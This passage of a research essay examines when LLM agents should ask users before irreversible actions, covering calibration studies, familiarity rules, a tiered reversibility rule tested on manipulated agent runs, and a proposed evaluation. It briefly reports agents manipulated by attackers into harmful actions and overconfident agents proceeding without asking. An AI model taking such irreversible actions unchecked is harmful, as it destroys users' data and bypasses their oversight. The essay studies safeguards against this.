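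*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with average gaps between confidence and success of 24 to 66 percentage points. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that two standard measures of uncertainty performed close to chance on long tasks, apparently because failures arose from the way many steps fitted together. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks, which is a serious problem if the irreversible step comes early.

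These experiments mostly measure whether an agent will complete a task, not whether it knows what the user wants. An assistant could delete an archive without error even though the user wanted to keep it. The results therefore don't rule out a useful signal about preferences, but they give designers little reason to rely on a model's general confidence.

### Consequences missing from the agent's model

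Even an agent with well-calibrated probabilities can fail to ask, because it assigns no probability to consequences outside its model. If deleting the archive is harmless in every possibility the assistant considers, the assistant sees no value in asking, as with the mistaken prior that Carey describes.

A familiarity rule can help, because a new situation may look strange even when the agent has no idea what could go wrong. But the danger has to show up in the features the agent compares. Suppose an assistant has already deleted the 2016, 2017 and 2018 archives at the user's request. The 2019 archive is almost the same in size, format and age, so the assistant treats it as a familiar case, even if it is the only one that feeds the monthly report.

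Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case with X-rays. A spot 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm wide normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single smooth scale would put the two spots close together when they should be far apart. The remedy is a better description, which for the archive could include whether any program reads it. Either the designer has to know that such programs matter, or the agent has to learn it from examples.

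### A fixed rule for irreversible actions

A designer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by requiring it to ask before certain kinds of action. According to *POLAR*, existing safety mechanisms rarely check whether an action is irreversible before an agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi built a system that does. It sorts tool calls into five levels, from calls that change nothing to calls that nobody can undo, such as disclosing private information. The second level covers changes that the agent can reverse exactly, and the agent must ask before making any call above that level. The system assigns any call it doesn't recognise to the highest level.

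Under that default, an assistant that knows nothing about the monthly report still has to ask before permanently deleting the archive, because the rule depends on the type of action and not on a forecast of its consequences. Moving the archive to a recoverable folder needs no question if the system can restore it exactly. The rule also accounts for the details of each call and lowers the level only for forms that someone has identified as safe. A database command doesn't qualify just because it starts with the word for reading data, since such a command can also trigger changes.

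Waghmare and Sufi applied the rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could trace the harm to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have required it in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of private data, so they don't show that the levels themselves were better for identifying destructive actions.

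The rule didn't reduce the number of questions. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. It also treats a worthless temporary file the same as the archive if the deletion is permanent, so it can add to approval fatigue.

Someone also has to assign the levels. One of the researchers reviewed the draft levels with the help of AI suggestions, agreeing with only 75 of 148 and choosing a higher level for 67. The tool developers' own labels would have changed whether the agent had to ask in 61 of 481 cases. Tests also showed that the listed way to undo a commit, which records changes to a software project, failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress.

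A fixed rule raises z to 1 for the archive. If the assistant would otherwise recognise the need to ask 79 per cent of the time, the rule adds about 4. That is worthwhile if the rule causes fewer than four needless questions at a penalty of 1 each, or fewer than 20 at 0.2 each if the assistant can put them in a list. The rule guarantees that the assistant asks, but the question may still fail to remind the user of the report.

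*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents need deliberate pauses because their decision to proceed is usually invisible. As *AgentAbstain* describes the proposal, a checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions, the evidence or the agent's authority are incomplete, then directs the agent to ask, check further or hand over the task. This would produce fewer questions than a rule to ask before every action, but something must still detect what is missing.

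### A test with hidden consequences

Researchers could compare these approaches using copies of real workspaces whose owners agree to take part. Agents would do several weeks of ordinary work, including deletions, payments and messages. Some irreversible steps would have a harmful consequence that the instructions didn't mention, and each would be matched with a harmless step that looked the same in the instructions. The agent could discover half of the harmful consequences through a read-only search, while only the owner would know about the rest. Some tools should also be new to both the agents and whoever wrote the rules.

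The researchers would run the same work under four arrangements, with the agent deciding when to ask by its own judgement, a confidence threshold, a familiarity rule or a fixed rule. For each, they would measure the share of harmful steps the agent asked about and the number of questions it asked about harmless ones. With about 700 harmful steps per arrangement, they could estimate that share to within three percentage points if it were near 80 per cent.

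Judging by the archive example, an assistant with a truthful user must recognise the need to ask more than 58 per cent of the time to do better than never deleting anything, and more than 76 per cent of the time to do better than always hiding the archive for 30 days. If agents exceeded 76 per cent on their own judgement and asked few needless questions, designers could let them decide when to ask. If only the fixed rule exceeded it, designers would have to specify the irreversible actions in advance and accept the extra questions. In cases where only the owner knew of the danger, the researchers should also record whether the question led the owner to mention it.
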